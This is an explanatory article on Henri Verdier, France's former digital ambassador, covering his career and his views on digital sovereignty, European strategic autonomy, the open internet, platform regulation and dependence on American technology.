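# Henri Verdier on digital sovereignty and European strategic autonomy in technology

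## Who Henri Verdier is and where his views are recorded

Henri Verdier (born 1968) is a French internet entrepreneur and former senior official. He ran the French state's digital directorate from 2015 to 2018, served as France's ambassador for digital affairs from 2018 to 2025, and now heads the foundation of Inria, France's public research institute for computer science. He argues that Europe must be able to set its own digital rules and switch suppliers, and that it can do so without closing its market or breaking up the internet.

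The argument for digital sovereignty starts from Europe's dependence on foreign technology. *La souveraineté ne se décrète pas, elle se construit* (2026), by the editors of the trade paper Le Monde Informatique, describes Europe as totally dependent on the main American suppliers for its computing, from software and servers to the cloud (storage and processing power rented over the internet). Verdier told a parliamentary inquiry, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2026), that American technology giants also lay nearly 80 percent of new undersea cables, and he listed access to rare earths, metals over which China has leverage, as a separate problem. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Claude Fable, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. Lellouche (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, reported the cut-off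 alongside the French president's call to prefer European technology.

### From start-ups to the state

Verdier came to government from business. He studied at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective colleges, and founded Odile Jacob Multimédia, an e-learning publisher. According to Polytechnique Insights, the review of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, he worked on innovation at the media group Lagardère from 2007 and on foresight at the Institut Télécom from 2009, and then worked at MFG Labs, a data company that he co-founded and left in 2012. From 2008 to January 2013 he also chaired Cap Digital, an association of digital firms and laboratories around Paris. He has said that he had three companies of his own, and he mentions them when someone suspects him of wanting the state to do everything itself.

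In January 2013, Verdier took over Etalab, the prime minister's office for open data, meaning government data that anyone may download and reuse. Its new portal, data.gouv.fr, opened that December and let citizens add their own data. The government made him its chief data officer in September 2014. On 23 September 2015, the Council of Ministers put him in charge of Dinsic, the interministerial directorate for the state's information systems, now called Dinum.

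That post carried less power than its title suggests. Verdier said in 2026 that the directorate runs a network across the ministries, can set common rules on matters such as accessibility, and can suspend a project of more than 8 million euros that it considers badly designed. It does not recruit for the ministries' own IT departments or set their budgets. Much of his later impatience with how France buys software comes from watching those purchases closely without controlling them.

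Sources disagree on the dates of his career. A decree of 24 October 2018 named him ambassador, according to *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a study of the post by the think tank Renaissance Numérique. Polytechnique Insights gives 15 November. The foreign ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2019* says he started work on 15 December, which is the best date for the change of job. Renaissance Numérique also dates his appointment to Dinsic to 2018, three years too late. Verdier said under oath that he joined the directorate in 2015, but also that he spent "six" and then "seven" years there. September 2015 to December 2018 is only a little over three years. Six years is possible only if he was counting from his arrival at Etalab, and seven is too long even then.

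He left the ambassador's post in 2025 and became director general of the Inria Foundation that October. The government appointed Clara Chappaz, a former digital minister, to succeed him by a decree of 10 December 2025, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*.

### What a digital ambassador does

The foreign ministry asked Verdier, as digital ambassador, a post without an embassy, to coordinate the drafting of France's positions on international digital questions and then defend them before other governments, companies and civil society. The subjects included cyberattacks, terrorist videos, artificial intelligence and the management of internet addresses. In 2019 alone, he made 35 trips abroad and took part in 36 conferences.

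He did this with very few people, starting with a team of three. In October 2020 he told deputies in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2020) that he had five, and that some fifty officials elsewhere in the ministry handled digital files but answered to other directors. In June 2025 Renaissance Numérique counted seven full-time equivalents, including Verdier. Denmark, a far smaller country, had twelve people in Copenhagen doing comparable work and others in Silicon Valley.

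The ambassador's mandate did not cover what French ministries buy. Paris Blockchain Week, a conference where Chappaz was a speaker, explains in its biography of her that a minister makes domestic policy through regulation, funding and legislation, while the ambassador represents France abroad. The post was weak even inside the foreign ministry. Renaissance Numérique found that other departments paid the ambassador limited attention and sometimes bypassed him, notably on cybersecurity, and that the president's office led on big events such as the 2025 AI summit in Paris. His colleagues did learn to consult him early, because whatever he said in public committed French diplomacy. It would therefore be unfair to blame him for French software contracts signed between 2018 and 2025, but also a mistake to read his speeches from those years as private opinions.

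### Platforms, and the state as a platform

The idea behind most of Verdier's later positions predates both offices. In 2012 he and Nicolas Colin published *L'Âge de la multitude* ("The Age of the Multitude"), a book about how the large internet companies make money. They argued that the main source of value in the digital economy lies outside the firm, among billions of educated, equipped and connected people, and that the traditional explanation of production by capital and labour misses it. In their view, a company grows by getting those people to create things on its platform.

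A firm opens something it owns, such as a map or a login system, so that outsiders can build on it through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use another. The outsiders invent services that the firm would never have thought of, and their users leave behind data, links and content. The firm then captures part of the value. Verdier's favourite example is Google's search engine, which draws on hyperlinks that millions of people wrote for their own reasons.

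The book's tone was cheerful, but the same mechanism explains how dependence arises. Anyone who builds on a firm's platform accepts its terms, which the firm can change. In 2018 Google raised the price of its map interface, by a factor of a hundred for some customers. Verdier, then at Dinsic, saw local state offices close websites because they could not afford 3,000 euros a year. No one could have identified relying on the free map as a mistake beforehand.

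Colin and Verdier ended the book by hypothesizing that a state could adopt the strategy too. Verdier called this the platform state. Governments hold assets that others need, such as registers of companies, addresses and proofs of identity. If they publish these as small reusable components, and stop building each IT system as a single block, other offices, firms and associations can assemble new services quickly. At Dinsic, Verdier found that the administration was far from this. Some offices were using a seventh-generation copy of the national company register, with entries up to six months out of date, because the live version was too complicated to access. An API removes the need for such copies by giving offices direct access to the live register.

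The idea has to change when it is applied to governments. A company opens its assets to keep a share of what others earn with them, and a dominant company can squeeze those others later. Verdier wants the state to supply the shared layer and to make sure that nobody, itself included, turns it into a monopoly. In 2017 he and Pierre Pezziardi, who had worked with him on the state's small in-house software teams, made this case in a pamphlet, *Des startups d'État à l'État plateforme*. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy who led the questioning in 2026, summarised its purpose as keeping users from becoming prisoners of the American giants.

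Marie-Christine Combes reviewed the book's second edition in La Fonda's *L'âge de la multitude* in July 2016 and called its analysis resolutely optimistic. Colin and Verdier had warned that without a political revolution the digital one could produce a deeply unequal world. Combes asked whether that world had not already arrived, since only 42 percent of humanity then had internet access. That figure is now out of date, but her other worry, that platforms can harvest people's creativity as easily as release it, has held up much better. Verdier seems to have come to share it. His next book on the subject, written with Jean-Louis Missika in 2022, was *Le Business de la haine* ("The Business of Hate"), about social networks and democracy.

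### The vocabulary

French and European officials often use the terms in this debate loosely. Verdier uses *digital sovereignty* to mean a people's ability to make democratic decisions about technology and see them take effect. A country lacks it if, for example, its parliament votes to keep pornography away from children and the websites ignore the vote. He has spent a good deal of time telling foreign colleagues that it does not mean state control of what people read online.

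*Strategic autonomy* means having enough capacity and bargaining power to make one's own choices while still relying on others for some things, which makes it more modest than independence. A town hall that rents its email from an American company but could switch suppliers within a fortnight has a little of it. *Protectionism* means shielding domestic firms from foreign competition, for instance by requiring the town hall to buy a French product at ten times the going price.

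*Digital commons* are software, data and standards that a community maintains and anyone may reuse. For example, a walker who corrects a footpath on OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map, improves it for every hiking app that uses it. An *open standard* is a published technical rule that any firm may implement, such as the ones that let email pass between providers. *Digital public infrastructure* consists of shared building blocks governed by public rules, which private firms use to offer competing services. In India, the state obliges banks to offer a free payment interface, so shoppers can choose among hundreds of rival payment apps. Verdier earlier used the term *platform state* for much the same ambition. A French example is FranceConnect, a single login for many public services.

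An *extraterritorial law* is a national law that claims to bind people, firms or data abroad. For example, an American court can order an American company to hand over a French patient's file from a data centre it runs near Paris. The European Union has two main laws for large platforms. Under the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), a social network must account for how it handles risks such as harassment. The *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) addresses market power. For example, it forbids a dominant search engine from favouring its own shopping service in the results. *Multi-stakeholder governance* means that companies, researchers and civil society make rules alongside states. ICANN, the body that oversees internet names such as those ending in .org, works this way, and Verdier held France's seat there.

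### Where to find his views, and how far to trust each record

Verdier's views are recorded in many scattered sources. As head of Dinsic, he answered questions on European digital sovereignty for France's economic and social council (CESE), which published the exchange on 6 November 2018 as *Henri VERDIER (direction interministérielle du numérique)* (2018). He had been named ambassador by decree but had not yet taken up the post, so the exchange reflects his views as the state's head of IT. The 2020 hearing and an interview with the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, record his views as ambassador. He also contributed to a volume on digital public services from CIRIEC-France (2025), an association for research on the public and social economy. The sworn hearing of 10 March 2026 and an essay, "Towards a Collective Ownership of AI", on the Open Government Partnership's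 *Henri Verdier* page date from his time at Inria.

In his statements as ambassador, Verdier did not always make clear whether he was giving the French government's position or his own. In 2020 he told deputies that he would set out the idea of digital sovereignty "that France proposes to Europe", which is clearly a government position. A few sentences later he called the digital revolution a new industrial revolution "in my view". He also adapted his vocabulary to his audience. In 2026 he explained that French diplomats had learned to say "strategic autonomy" or "self-determination" because "sovereignty" alarmed their European partners. A change of term between two of his speeches is therefore weak evidence that his views had changed.

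Verdier spoke more freely under oath. He told the 2026 inquiry that he had always thought it a mistake for France's domestic intelligence service to buy from Palantir, the American data-analysis company, which would have been awkward for a serving ambassador to say. He made clear that he was not speaking for Inria, and when Chatelain asked about a pending European reform, he said he had not studied it in detail. But sworn testimony can still contain errors of memory, and his six or seven years at Dinsic are one example. The transcript also gives a figure of 2.6 billion dollars for "our" military spending, against 1,000 billion for the United States. France alone spends tens of billions, so either Verdier or the stenographer made a mistake. Numbers he gave from memory need a second source. He was also partly assessing his own work. The inquiry heard 112 people, according to Theatrum Belli's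 *Dépendances numériques*, and Verdier was the first.

An interview read alone can also give a darker picture than Verdier was willing to swear to. In one, he said that firms that lose a public contract complain to politicians, even to the prime minister. When Chatelain reminded him of this, he replied that he had said it in a moment of irritation and stood by it, but added that he had never seen pressure distort an award. Broadcast dates can mislead as well. Couchet (2021), in *Ambassadeur pour le numérique*, lists a live radio interview with Verdier on 5 January 2021, and Gonnu (2021), in *Henri Verdier*, notes that the station ran it again on 18 May, so the two broadcasts contain the same conversation.

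The last source is his projects, which are the best check on the others because other people can count their users and costs. They are still an imperfect measure of his ideas, because a login system or messaging service also depends on budgets, on ministries choosing to use it, and on successors keeping it running. Several of the figures in circulation also come from Verdier himself.

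## What he argued as ambassador: autonomy without protectionism, on an open internet

Verdier gave his fullest account of his position as ambassador on 15 October 2020, to deputies studying how to build French and European digital sovereignty. He told them that a country that wants to be sovereign can choose protectionism, behind a firewall that filters what enters its networks from abroad, or hegemony, with others depending on its technology. France proposed strategic autonomy instead. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, this meant being able to regulate privacy, run an industrial policy, set a national cybersecurity doctrine and ban certain suppliers.

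He recommended this route because it threatens nobody. France can be sovereign in this sense alongside Germany or Spain, and can offer the same model to partners in Africa and Latin America. The argument is sound against hegemony, since two countries cannot dominate each other. It is weaker against protectionism, because China and Russia can both filter their networks at once. At most, countries that close their markets make poor allies, because each deprives the other's firms of customers.

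His list also includes banning suppliers. Whether a ban is protectionist depends on the government's reason for it. Banning equipment because a foreign state could use it to switch off the phone network is a security decision, while banning the same equipment because a French rival needs the order is protectionism. A banned supplier may see little difference between autonomy and protectionism, and other countries often have to take the stated reason on trust.

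Verdier admitted that France had used up some of that trust. Perhaps, he said, it had too often invoked sovereignty to defend struggling companies close to those in power, or out of a protectionist impulse, and was now suffering the consequences. He also warned the deputies that some witnesses might confuse sovereignty with a French industry that makes everything itself. French capital does not guarantee autonomy, because the law or technology a company depends on can still take away its freedom to act. He made a similar point in 2026 when he spoke of changing the tyrant's nationality.

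Renaissance Numérique's *Digital Sovereignty* (2021), the proceedings of a conference that Verdier's office helped set up, gives a practical example. Guillaume Poupard, then head of France's cybersecurity agency, explained that the government would accept American technology even in its most trusted cloud services, as long as only European law applied to them. Which country's courts could demand the data mattered more than where the software came from, so a partnership between the French host OVH and Google might qualify.

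### The four dimensions

Verdier credited part of his argument to his foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian. In *Beyond 1989*, a 2019 speech in Prague, Le Drian had called for a European digital sovereignty "neither isolationist nor dominating" and proposed four projects to build it. Verdier presented these projects to the deputies as the position of French diplomacy.

Verdier put security first. A country is not sovereign, he said, if someone can unplug it with a snap of the fingers or if it gives a foreign power the source code of its electrical installations. He thought debates about sovereignty often neglected security because they tended to start from competition or industrial policy, while other bodies dealt with it.

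The second dimension was the power to create. In digital technology, inventors determine what there is to regulate. Nobody would have thought of regulating search engines before they existed. Verdier included culture and research in this power, as well as companies. He said that countries with a serious digital industry have usually developed a national cinema too, and that San Francisco benefited from having Los Angeles nearby. The cinema comparison is suggestive at best, since large, rich countries tend to have both.

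The third was the power to set norms, and his example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He said that California and Mexico had passed similar laws, India was preparing one, and the EU had formally recognized Japan's protections. European firms would benefit because they already met the most widely shared rules. But he rejected the idea that America could run the companies while Europe wrote the rules. Good rules need researchers and long practice, and the GDPR grew out of a French law some forty years old, which originally protected citizens against their own administration.

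At the 2021 conference, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned that Europe risked overselling the GDPR's influence, and that the EU never came up in many discussions of technology governance in Silicon Valley and Asia. Denmark's tech ambassador, Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, added that nobody wins a game by being the referee. Verdier already concedes Larsen's point in his second dimension.

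The last dimension was control of the resources on which others innovate. Most French start-ups make phone apps, he said, and so rely on half a dozen companies for logins, payments and maps. He described this as dependence and "servility". Le Drian had described this project as protecting common, open infrastructure from monopolies. Verdier still saw digital commons as part of the answer but also wanted an industrial strategy on a European scale.

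He acknowledged that each European response tends to turn into about fifteen, because governments struggle to agree on one company or one country. He also argued that imitating the leader does not work in markets where the winner takes nearly everything, so he preferred to prepare for the next technologies, including 6G, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. He liked Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure project, because it aimed to connect existing services rather than rely on a champion picked by the state.

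He also suggested that France might show solidarity by backing Swedish suppliers of 5G equipment, for example. That would help answer the complaint that "European" sovereignty means French companies, though an American or Chinese competitor could still call it protectionism.

### Sovereignty that countries can share

France had historically distrusted European sovereignty as a threat to its own, while federalists wanted to move power to Brussels. Verdier thought cybersecurity offered an alternative to both positions, which he called "interoperable" sovereignty. He wanted national agencies to work together without merging, as interoperable computer systems do.

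His example was a common scale for the severity of cyberattacks. If French and Dutch agencies each investigated an attack on a hospital and graded it on the same scale, each would immediately understand how serious the other's case was. They could then decide faster whether to ask for European sanctions, while each kept control of its own investigation and its power to respond.

Some of this already existed. Poupard described a network that national response teams use to exchange sensitive information quickly during an attack, and an EU directive that set common security rules for critical operators but left supervision to each country. He hoped mutual assistance would come next.

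The arrangement suits problems that mainly require sharing information, but it is slower when Europe needs a single decision. Schaake pointed out that 27 authorities had each judged whether equipment from the Chinese company Huawei was safe enough for their networks, in what was supposed to be a single market. In the United States, one executive order could settle such a question.

### The open internet and the companies on it

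Authoritarian governments also talk about digital sovereignty. In Annales des Mines' *La souveraineté numérique* (2023), the political scientist Julien Nocetti explains that China and Russia have long understood it as control over information, including what people publish and the messages they exchange. Alina Polyakova, head of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), raised this with Verdier in an undated interview.

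The interview probably took place in March 2022. In it, Verdier said that *Le Business de la haine*, which came out that year, would appear in two weeks. CEPA advertised the conversation as France was taking on the presidency of the EU Council, which it held for the first half of 2022. The Star's *Russia's invasion is accelerating Splinternet, French envoy says* (2022) also places him in Washington in March.

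Verdier answered in the CEPA interview that France was talking about "being free on the Internet", not about the state's right to control it. His definition ties sovereignty to what the people decide, which is a good reply for a country with free elections and independent courts. But a censor can also claim to carry out the people's will, and the idea of digital sovereignty gives no grounds for rejecting that claim, so the safeguards have to come from elsewhere. Nocetti adds that some practices of democratic states have moved closer to authoritarian ones, though on a much smaller scale.

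Verdier then distinguished the internet from the companies that use it. He described the internet as a neutral, decentralised network with multi-stakeholder governance, and a social network as a business that chooses what its users see and doesn't let outsiders freely add services or inspect its algorithms. On this view, Europe can regulate Facebook without damaging the internet. He had told the deputies much the same in 2020, saying that anyone who opens Facebook or TikTok enters a private space under private law, namely the terms of use.

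It can restrict the trade in personal data too. Verdier told Polyakova that a single global data market is not a fundamental right. He liked to cite American election campaigns, which use databases on individual voters that European law would not allow. In 2020 he said these databases held 50 pieces of information per voter, and in the CEPA interview he said 200.

Laure de La Raudière, one of the deputies at the 2020 hearing, doubted that there was still a global internet to save. She said that China had its own, the United States was moving to ban TikTok, and American companies dominated everywhere outside China. She argued that with regional internets, Europe could apply its laws clearly on its own territory and sign cooperation agreements with other regions. She asked about the benefits and drawbacks of the French doctrine, and admitted that she was being deliberately provocative.

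Verdier first corrected her. He had not said that France should do "everything" to keep the internet global, because his chequebook would not allow it. Fragmentation, he went on, would hamper free expression, weaken understanding between peoples and cost the world economy growth. Speaking for himself, he added that an open network on which nobody needs permission to innovate had produced an extraordinary run of inventions. His hopes then depended on which technical layer of the internet was at stake:

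- **The basic protocols**, which let any machine exchange data with any other, could survive. Huawei had proposed a more centralised replacement at the UN's telecommunications agency, but some countries would never accept it.
- **The directory of names**, which leads a browser to the right machine, was already under attack. Some states make their operators use a filtered national version. A resourceful user can get around the filter, so the censorship works on the majority but not on everyone.
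- **Applications** would differ from country to country. India had blocked new downloads of TikTok, and Verdier accepted that such bans could be part of a negotiating strategy.

Verdier conceded a good deal in this reply, saying that there would never be an identical internet with the same laws everywhere and that what mattered was to preserve its core. But China already shares that core. Verdier told Polyakova that the Chinese live in a separate digital space on the same technical infrastructure, which he found sad. Either shared protocols are enough to keep the internet open, in which case an open internet is compatible with heavy censorship, or they are not, and the internet has already broken up, as La Raudière said.

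Her proposal, under which European law would apply in Europe, is close to his in practice. They differ mainly on the default, since he wanted the network to stay open except where a particular law restricts it, while she was asking whether Europe might do better to start from separate regions. She had asked about costs, but he gave no figures for the lost growth.

Tariq Krim, a French internet entrepreneur who also wrote in the Annales des Mines issue, attacks the open internet for a different reason. He argues that part of the French elite embraced it in the 1990s as a utopia and demanded immediate integration, without checking whether the country's strong telecoms industry could prosper under it. Verdier, by contrast, told La Raudière that France Télécom's engineers had not believed in the internet and had expected it to be exorbitantly expensive.

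In 2020 he thought the battle for the core was not lost. By March 2022 he was warning that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was speeding up a "Splinternet", a forced division of cyberspace between political blocs. Russia was tightening its censorship, and Ukraine was calling for Russia to be taken offline.

### Laws that reach across borders

Verdier was uneasy about the growing number of extraterritorial laws and acknowledged that Europe had passed some too. The GDPR protects people in Europe whatever the nationality of the company handling their data, so a Californian firm with French customers has to obey it. He said that Europe had not been the first to pass such laws, but that this did not excuse it.

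The committee's chairman, Jean-Luc Warsmann, pressed him on the point. Verdier answered that Europe must protect its citizens' fundamental freedoms from anyone, including foreign states. He said France would not accept a foreign authority taking data stored in Europe on its own initiative. Whatever its reasons, the authority should go through the state concerned, using the existing channels for cooperation between courts. Declaring a national law extraterritorial could only be a last resort, he said, and would rarely settle a dispute. He promised to send a written contribution after consulting the ministry's lawyers.

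Verdier only partly explained how the GDPR differs from American orders for data stored in Europe, but the difference is real. The GDPR sets conditions for dealing with people in Europe, much as a car maker must meet European safety standards to sell cars there. An American order for files held near Paris bypasses the French authorities. But in either case, the company may face two incompatible legal duties, and the American government can say that it is also protecting its citizens, in its case from crime.

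Other Europeans were less cautious about exporting their rules. At the 2021 conference, Anna-Michelle Asimakopoulou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, said digital sovereignty included the power to "rule" over the rest of the world by extending Europe's rules. That is hard to reconcile with Verdier's claim that European autonomy rivals nobody. His pride in the GDPR as an international standard raises a milder form of the same problem, although California and India were free to write different laws.

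### Diplomacy with companies in the room

Verdier wanted states to have a larger role in internet governance without taking it over. He told the deputies that individual freedom is weaker without a sovereign state, especially in a world of giant monopolies and mass surveillance. But France did not treat these companies as fellow sovereigns. Verdier said it regarded them as economic forces and had no embassy to them, whereas Denmark's tech ambassador had planned to negotiate with them.

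The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in 2018 shortly before he became ambassador, brought the two kinds of actor together. By his count, 78 states, 650 companies and 350 non-governmental organisations had endorsed its principles by October 2020. At the United Nations, two rival working groups on cybersecurity, one started by the United States and the other by Russia, had become paralysed, and France was proposing a single successor.

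He acknowledged that France's positions did not always win a majority at the UN, so the Call helped by showing that companies and civil society supported them. He also said that it illustrated international unanimity on applying international law to cyberspace, which is too strong, since most of the UN's 193 members had not signed. The Call was more useful in practice for opening a discussion of what companies owe their customers. He said that selling a connected device with the default password "adminadmin" is simply criminal.

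The Christchurch Call dealt with terrorist content. According to Verdier, after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook spent hours debating what counted as terrorism while users kept copying the video of the attack. He said people tried to repost it a million times on Facebook and 400,000 times on YouTube in the following week. France and New Zealand then negotiated a division of labour. States detect and report terrorist content, companies remove it quickly and account for what they do, and civil society monitors both. After a company removes a video reported by police, a shared database helps other companies block new copies.

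One clear result of the Call was that the companies' joint body for this work, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, gained an independent structure, its own director and an advisory board with five states and five civil-society representatives. Verdier called the overall record entirely positive, but he had helped to negotiate the Call and gave the deputies no figures on how much faster companies now removed content.

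In November 2019 the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org, the internet domain many charities use, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. ICANN had to approve the change, and Verdier wrote to it to object. Digital Watch's *French Ambassador for Digital Affairs writes to ICANN on .org sale* summarises his fears that a private owner could raise prices, sell users' data or restrict free expression. He asked ICANN not to decide until its committee of governments had studied the sale.

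ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April 2020 because the sale would have turned a non-profit into a company with a 360-million-dollar loan to repay, under an owner that had never run such a registry and would not fully disclose its investors (ICANN, *Approved Board Resolutions*, 2020). More than 10.5 million domain names depended on the registry.

Verdier told the deputies that the French government was the only body that wanted to stop the sale, and that it had succeeded through argument and alliances. Records show that others also campaigned against it. ICANN received over 30 letters, the first arriving two days after the announcement, and protesters gathered outside its Los Angeles offices. The price was 1.13 billion dollars according to CircleID's *Dot org sale delayed after California's attorney general letter* (2020), not the 1.5 billion he remembered. He also described ICANN as the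 seller, which it was not.

Verdier did credit California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, with a key role, which he attributed to a warning about twenty years of unpaid taxes. ICANN's detailed account of Becerra's letter lists debt, secrecy and the future of the registry, but not back taxes. Becerra quoted ICANN's founding articles, which describe the internet as "owned by no single nation". He could press the point because his office supervised Californian non-profits, including ICANN. ICANN's board said his letter alone did not decide the matter. Even so, California could investigate ICANN and threaten further action, whereas France could only argue. The example supports Verdier's view that governments can improve multi-stakeholder decisions by taking part, but it also exposes the dependence on American law that he wanted Europe to reduce.

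### Why the neighbours distrusted the word

In Prague, Le Drian acknowledged that Central Europeans, who had regained their national sovereignty only thirty years earlier, were wary of the phrase "European sovereignty". He assured them that France did not want a Brussels version of the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow had claimed the right to limit its allies' independence. In The Hague the following January, he addressed a different suspicion. Le Drian (2020), in *Speech by Mr Jean-Yves Le Drian*, promised Dutch diplomats that he was not proposing a "27-party Colbertism", named after the minister of Louis XIV who built up French industry under state direction, and joked that this meant something coming from a Frenchman.

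The distrust went well beyond those two countries. Thibaut Kleiner, a European Commission official, said at the 2021 conference that many member states had been quite reluctant to use the word because they associated it with nationalism or even protectionism. Commercial concerns were another reason for caution. Schaake recalled that when President Macron raised the idea of a digital tax, the United States made threats and countries such as the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Ireland objected. Some critics thought the French were being grandiose. Portuese (2022), in *Digital France*, compared French digital policy to Balzac's perfumer César Birotteau, whose success gives him delusions of grandeur that ruin him.

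"Strategic autonomy" was easier to say than "sovereignty". Europeans already used the term in defence, where Le Drian told the Czechs that it meant the same as burden-sharing within NATO. It also suggested that autonomy was a matter of degree. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Digital Sovereignty* describes it in terms of dependencies that a country accepts or chooses, and notes that no country, not even the United States, is fully sovereign in technology. Verdier used the term in the same way. *European technological sovereignty* (Chrétien and Drouard, 2022) quotes him as saying that many people see hegemony in sovereignty but "we see it as a question of strategic autonomy". He meant more by it than a polite synonym, since in 2020 he had presented it as one of several routes to sovereignty.

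The argument over the word "sovereignty" continued after Verdier left the post. At a European internet governance meeting in May 2026, Anna Neves, who works for the Portuguese government, still preferred "strategic autonomy" because sovereignty made her think of nations and flags. Fabrizia Benini of the European Commission defended "digital sovereignty", arguing that democratic self-government was at stake, according to Digital Watch's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Verdier had given Polyakova a similar answer four years earlier. In June 2026, the Commission presented a "technological sovereignty package", as Buhler (2026) recounts in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance*.

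## What he said after leaving office, and what his projects show

As ambassador, Verdier had mostly explained what France wanted. On 10 March 2026, he testified under oath to the National Assembly's inquiry into digital dependence about what he thought was already going wrong. He could not understand why people failed to see it, according to the hearing transcript (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2026).

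Verdier gave no source for his 80 percent figure on undersea cables. The figure covers only new cables, so it is better evidence of where ownership is heading than of who controls the network today. He also pointed to a less familiar dependence on American infrastructure for geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape and of things like sea level. He said this infrastructure has had no funding for nearly a decade and could eventually collapse.

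He illustrated his economic argument with Deliveroo, the meal-delivery company. He cited a March 2025 study by Anses, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, on riders who take instructions from an algorithm and never meet a manager. Their hourly pay, he said, had fallen by 35 percent in two years, and "we are all" on the way to becoming Deliveroo riders. He meant that once a firm's core business depends on someone else's software or AI, the owner of that technology can keep adjusting prices until the firm is little more than a subcontractor.

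That is a prediction, and it fits best where a firm has no other way to reach its customers. Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, put European companies' purchases of American software and cloud services at 264 billion euros, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026). That is a large sum, but it does not show that the buyers have lost control of their own trade.

### The judge who lost his bank card

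Verdier gave the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States sanctioned Guillou in August 2025 for authorising arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Verdier said that Guillou lost access overnight to Uber, Amazon, Netflix and Deliveroo, and to some French services whose payments pass through an American company such as PayPal.

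Guillou gave the inquiry a similar account on 8 April. According to the inquiry's final report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), Booking and Expedia cancelled his hotel reservations, and he lost his bank card. A Google executive confirmed that he could no longer open a Gmail account.

European companies caused part of the trouble, though. Two insurers, AXA and MSH International, stopped reimbursing Guillou's medical costs without telling him, although he had been treated in Europe and the payments involved neither dollars nor any American party. No American court has confirmed that European banks must apply such sanctions to transactions in euros. Verdier had anticipated this problem when he said that Europe could at least ask its firms not to be overzealous. Replacing the American services that cut Guillou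 off with European ones would not stop European insurers from withholding payments because they fear Washington.

The EU has a law for such cases, the blocking regulation of 1996. It forbids European firms to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex and lets them claim damages. Verdier was wrong to say that nobody had ever activated it. The European Commission extended it in 2018 to American sanctions on Iran, but has not extended it to the sanctions on the ICC. France, Belgium and Slovenia want it to, but other governments fear new tariffs, and opponents point out that a company could face punishment under both European and American law.

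### Four levers

Verdier said that all powers, including the United States, depend on one another. When Donald Trump announced an extra tax on Chinese goods, Beijing threatened to raise the price of rare earths, and the dispute ended within three weeks. Verdier did not conclude that Europe should make everything itself. In his view, Europe's problem is that it does not yet have enough weight for the other powers to take it seriously.

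China's threat worked because the United States could not quickly buy elsewhere. Verdier's best example of similar European leverage is the size of the EU market. When Spain tried to make Google pay newspapers for the articles it displayed, Google closed Google News there and hinted that it would do the same in Germany. Google began to pay after the EU adopted an EU-wide copyright directive. Verdier therefore wanted regulation to stay European, while France could go ahead on research and industry without waiting for everyone to agree.

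He wanted to use at least four levers: support for start-ups, national integration, regulation and open standards. National integration means keeping a whole chain of production in the country, as France does in defence. He thought the cloud took up too much of the debate, because French providers already match the best technically and mainly need help with selling, and he saw social networks and AI as much harder problems.

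He also called a properly competitive market a reasonable form of autonomy. If a hundred suppliers compete fairly for a contract, none of them can dictate terms. Competition can conflict with national integration, which tends to produce one dominant firm, so Verdier wanted to keep strict rules on monopolies whatever their nationality.

### Paying for things in India

Among working models, Verdier most admires India's payment system, UPI, which dates from 2016. A shopper approves a payment in any payment app she likes, and the app sends the instruction through a common interface that the state requires every bank to offer for free. Her bank then debits her account and the seller's bank credits his, even if the seller uses a different app. She can change apps without changing banks.

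Verdier said that more than 600 services compete in this way and that Google holds most of the market, though he gave no source for either claim. Google's lead would not undermine his argument, because in his account Google owns neither the data nor the infrastructure and so cannot disconnect its rivals. He added that the system is cheap to run because it consists mostly of rules for how programs exchange data and does not need vast data centres. In 2024 it had more than 500 million users and carried 3.2 trillion dollars, according to the final Assemblée nationale report.

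The same approach is also used outside banking. In Bangalore, Verdier said, a union of rickshaw drivers wondered why they should give Uber 40 percent of their income. The union commissioned its own booking app for about 5,000 euros, which was possible because an open standard called Beckn already provided a common format for journeys, identities and transactions.

The architects of these systems told Verdier they think the state should step in when a monopoly could capture a market, or when so many people need a service, such as digital identity, that billing each use would be absurd. They also worry about middlemen who serve two sides at once. Verdier said that nobody knows whether Uber is working for the driver or the passenger, so it can take a cut from both. They leave everything else to private firms.

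Payments are an unusually easy case because a transfer is a short, standard message. Moving a ministry's documents and habits out of Microsoft Office is a longer and less standardized task. The Indian scheme also works as Verdier describes only because the state compelled the banks to take part, though he called it far from a government initiative because a mix of public and private groups developed it. Europe would probably have to compel its banks too.

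Brazil's central bank launched a similar system, Pix, in 2020, and delayed a rival payment service from WhatsApp that was arriving at the same time. Luca Belli, a professor who testified to the inquiry, said that the bank acted to protect competition and data. The delay also gave Pix time to grow without a powerful foreign rival, which is close to the kind of shelter that Verdier does not want to give French firms.

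### Palantir and the nationality of the tyrant

Verdier told the deputies that replacing an American monopoly with a French one would improve neither democracy nor the freedom of the market. It is not enough, he said, to change the tyrant's nationality ("Il ne suffit pas de changer la nationalité du tyran"). A French monopolist would be subject to French courts and could not cut off a French judge on Washington's orders, which is a real gain, but it could still raise prices for customers with no alternative.

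He applied this to Palantir, whose software the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, had used since 2015. He criticised the contract but had not audited it or taken part in the decision. When he raised his concerns, officials told him that Palantir could not reach the sensitive data because it was on machines cut off from any network, and he was willing to believe them.

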